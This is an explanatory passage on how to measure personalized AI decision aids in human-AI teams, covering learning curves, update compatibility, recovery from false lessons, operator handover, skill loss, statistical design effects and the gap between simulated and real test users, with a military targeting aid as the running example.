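**The learning curve of the pair** plots the joint score of a person and a system against the time they have worked together. Suppose new pairs decide correctly on 78 percent of pictures in their first session, then on 84, 87 and 88 percent, where they level off. With no comparison group, the developers could credit the whole ten-point gain to the system's adaptation. Now suppose a second group, whose system has its memory switched off, rises from 78 to 84 percent. Practice then accounts for six of the ten points, and adaptation for the other four.

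*MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how AI assistants' performance changed over repeated sessions with the same user. Each of 100 simulated users worked with an assistant through 20 sessions on each of five sets of problems. Assistants with a memory improved fastest in the early sessions and then leveled off. One small model solved slightly fewer problems with the memory than without it until the researchers trained it to take better notes. A trial with 19 real people suggested that memory helps, but its three sessions were too few to show where improvement levels off.

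Experiments with people often discard the early trials, when participants are still learning. In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), participants herded moving targets with an AI partner in 24 trials, and the researchers excluded the first six as practice. This is sensible for comparing partners once people are used to them, but a soldier who receives a new system the day before an operation will still be in the learning period that those results exclude.

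**Performance just after an update** is the team's score on its first decisions with the new version, compared with its score on its last decisions with the old one. Testers should also record how long the team takes to recover. Suppose a team that scored 88 percent before an update scores 82 percent on the first hundred boxes after it, 86 on the next hundred, 88 on the third, and 90 from then on. The team makes eight extra errors in the first 200 boxes and, after the first 300, two fewer errors per hundred than before the update, so it takes 700 boxes to offset the extra errors. A unit that reviews 1,000 boxes a day reaches that point within a day, but a Patriot crew might not see 700 missiles in a war.

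*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which online workers played a game that involved deciding whether objects were defective. They could accept an AI's answer or spend time working out the right one themselves. The AI erred on a particular kind of object, such as blue squares, which players could learn to recognize. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent. Teams did better when the update only removed errors, but when it also introduced errors on new kinds of objects, they did worse than teams that had kept the less accurate version.

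Developers can estimate this risk before any soldier sees the update:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

Suppose the old targeting aid is right on 85 of 100 pictures and the new one is right on 90, but the new one gets eight of those 85 wrong. Compatibility, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new one also gets right, is 77 / 85, or about 91 percent. Even so, eight of the new version's ten mistakes are on pictures where soldiers have learned to trust the aid.

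In tests on real data, Bansal and colleagues found compatibility as low as 40 percent, for a model that predicted deaths in hospital. They had trained the old version on 200 examples and the new one on 5,000, so updates to a mature model would probably change less. They also showed that penalizing new errors during training often improves compatibility considerably with little loss of accuracy. A clear description of the change should help too. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that teams usually return to their earlier performance as users revise their mental models, but may take longer if users can't tell how the model's reasoning has changed.

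**Recovery from a wrong adjustment** is measured by how many decisions the team makes, and how much harm is done, from when the system learns something false until the team returns to normal. Testers could teach the aid the false lesson that vehicles beside barns don't matter. Suppose a soldier notices after 60 pictures and deletes the lesson, and the aid ranks barns correctly again 20 pictures later. Recovery has then taken 80 pictures, during which the team missed five more launchers than a team whose aid never learned the lesson. The testers should check again the next morning, because the lesson may return. Richard and colleagues point out that old and corrected memories can coexist in an agent, and that a correction has to reach every other agent that copied the mistake.

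*VitaBench 2.0* (2026) tests a related skill in personal assistants. About 20 percent of the behavior in its user histories does not reflect what the user wants, and some preferences drift over the years. An assistant that does well is less likely to learn something false about its user, which would help when a soldier rejects a box by accident. A harder question for the military is whether the soldier would notice if the system did learn something false.

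**Transfer to a new operator** is the average score of people who take over an aid that has adapted to somebody else, minus the average score of similar people who start with a fresh aid. If newcomers score 74 percent with a predecessor's aid and 78 percent with a fresh one, transfer is −4 percentage points. Resetting the aid's memory at every handover would avoid this loss, but it would also erase what the aid had learned about the local terrain. Testers could try a third version that keeps the terrain data and deletes the data about the previous operator. If newcomers score 81 percent with that version, the developers should store the two kinds of data separately.

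Researchers have mostly studied the opposite case, in which an AI works with someone new. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) collected data from 119 people and found that teams scored higher with an agent designed to adapt to unfamiliar partners than with two comparison agents. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) tested new partners in a cooking game with 30 people, 20 of whom played in pairs alongside the AI. These results suggest that software can adjust to a new person quickly. A soldier who inherits a colleague's aid must also work out which of its behaviors came from the colleague.

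**The operator's skill without the system** is the change in a person's unaided score over a period of use, compared with the change among people who did the same job without the system:

skill lost = (unaided score before − after, with the system) − (unaided score before − after, without it)

If soldiers who use the aid for six months fall from 80 to 72 percent, while soldiers who search the video themselves fall from 80 to 79, the aid accounts for seven points of the decline. A manager needs this number to know whether the unit could carry on after an enemy jams the aid, and benchmarks that use simulated people can't provide it.

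### Twelve operators and 480 trials

A test of these measures can look much larger than it is. Suppose twelve operators complete 40 trials each, which makes 480. One operator has sharp eyes, another is careless, and each uses an aid that has learned their habits. An operator's 40 results therefore tend to resemble each other, and the fortieth adds less information than the first. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

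design effect = 1 + (trials per operator − 1) × correlation

effective number of trials = total trials / design effect

The correlation measures how similar one operator's results are to each other, from 0 (no more alike than results from different people) to 1 (all the same). If the correlation is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.3 = 12.7, and the 480 trials count as about 38 independent ones.

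Suppose the operators catch 60 percent of the wrong boxes. With 480 independent trials, the margin of error would be about four points either way. With 38, it is about 16 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 44 to 76 percent. Longer sessions hardly help:

| Operators | Trials each | Total trials | Effective trials at a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40 | 480 | 38 |
| 12 | 80 | 960 | 39 |
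| 24 | 40 | 960 | 76 |
| 48 | 10 | 480 | 130 |

If trials from the same operator have a correlation of 0.3, twelve operators can never count for more than 12 / 0.3 = 40 independent trials, however long they work. To estimate an average, testing 48 people briefly is much better than testing twelve at length. Some civilian researchers recruit more people. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) uses 7,200 trials from 240 people making decisions with AI, which would count as about 740 independent trials at the same correlation. But brief tests can't show a learning curve, so a program probably needs a large group for one or two sessions and a smaller group that continues for weeks.

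The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and testers should estimate the actual value in a pilot. At 0.05, the original 480 trials would count as 163 independent trials. Personalization probably raises the correlation, because the operators' systems come to differ as well as the operators themselves.

Twelve operators can be enough to measure how an update changes performance. If the same twelve complete 40 trials before the update and 40 after it, the stable differences between them cancel out, and the margin of error on the change is about five points. If one group of twelve uses the old version and another group uses the new one, the margin is about 22 points. The smaller margin assumes that the update affects everyone about equally. An update to a personalized aid may help one soldier and confuse another, and testers need more soldiers to measure how often each happens.

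The formula does not account for shared memory. If all twelve operators work with one aid that learns from all of them, the testers have observed only one learning history. To find out whether the aid usually learns something useful, they have to start several copies with empty memories and give each to a different group of operators.

### Simulated users

Most personalization benchmarks use recorded or simulated users because human participants are scarce. *AdaptArena* (2026) acknowledges that the ideal test would let a system learn from a person over a long period, but considers this too costly and too hard to scale and reproduce. It instead gives web agents recorded user histories, then tests them on new tasks that do not state the user's preferences.

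Other benchmarks test individual steps of the learning. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) separates acquiring a preference, selecting the right one for the situation and acting on it. That would help developers work out why the targeting aid applied a lesson about tractors to a port. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) gives an assistant credit for a question only if the answer helps in a later session. These benchmarks measure how the software learns, but they use recorded histories, so they can't show whether a soldier becomes complacent while using it.

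The gap between simulated and real users is now fairly well documented for customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight. It compared 31 such simulators with 451 real people who played the customer in the same 165 tasks. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of real people scored 92.7 against one another.

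The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start, showed little real uncertainty and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas people tended to push back. As a result, agents succeeded more often with them than with people. In a test of the targeting aid, such cooperative users would distort the recovery measure most, since a real soldier might argue with the aid, ignore it or switch it off. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users, so newer models may not solve the problem by themselves. Developers also train assistants on simulated users, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), so unrealistic behavior could affect the product as well as its test.

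Mehri and colleagues' simulated users have nearly the opposite flaw. They reject correct help if they dislike its style, and state their preference instead. The researchers designed them this way to isolate the effect of learning preferences, and note that real people can often use such help anyway. The design probably makes memory look more valuable than it would be to a soldier, who will take a correct answer in any format.

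Military research also has few human participants. DARPA's *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* describes a program that builds "digital twins" of varied human teammates to measure how often teams complete tasks and how the AI adapts. William & Mary (2025) reports that VirT-Lab, a related project with simulated people, left longer-term adaptation to later phases. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) models an officer and an AI planning a cyberattack on air defenses in a coastal city. In the simulation, both learned and trust grew for the first half hour, but trust then collapsed faster than the oversight rules could reduce the AI's authority. The researchers chose the equations and starting values, and no officers took part, so the result is a hypothesis to test on real staffs.

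In one experiment, people worked with a robot in simulated urban search and rescue. Exercises designed to help them learn together improved people's understanding of the robot but did not necessarily improve the team's performance. A benchmark therefore needs to measure team performance directly rather than infer it from how well people understand the system.

Vendors can also train on a public benchmark, either deliberately or because the test material ended up online. An assistant that had already seen the user profiles would seem to learn very fast. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) reduces this risk by hiding each synthetic user's 27 attributes from the assistant and testing it on combinations that do not occur in the training data. A military test office could keep its profiles secret, write new ones for every test, and bring in soldiers whose habits no vendor has seen.

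### Finding time for real operators

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) accept the usual objection that trials with real operators are slow. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, they propose three tiers of testing. Developers would screen every version of a system alone, use simulated people while they improve the design, and bring in real participants when the system approaches deployment. Simulated people would be used only for early screening, because they probably underrepresent fatigue, bias and the variety of real users. Shared test platforms would spread the cost. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) also call for standard testbeds in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a survey with co-authors from the Army Research Laboratory. By their count, nine of twelve earlier surveys of the field did not cover testbeds.

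At ten seconds a picture, the targeting aid's 480 trials take 80 minutes of soldiers' time. Recruiting ordinary soldiers takes longer, and so does waiting for them and the aid to adapt. If a test office had a group of soldiers who already used the old version, it could measure the drop after an update within the Pentagon's 30-day limit. It could measure transfer in the same month by having some of them swap workstations.

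Loss of skill takes months to appear, so the program would have to measure it after fielding. Every three months, soldiers could review 100 pictures with the aid switched off, which takes each soldier about 17 minutes. The approval could lapse if their unaided score fell below a limit set in advance.
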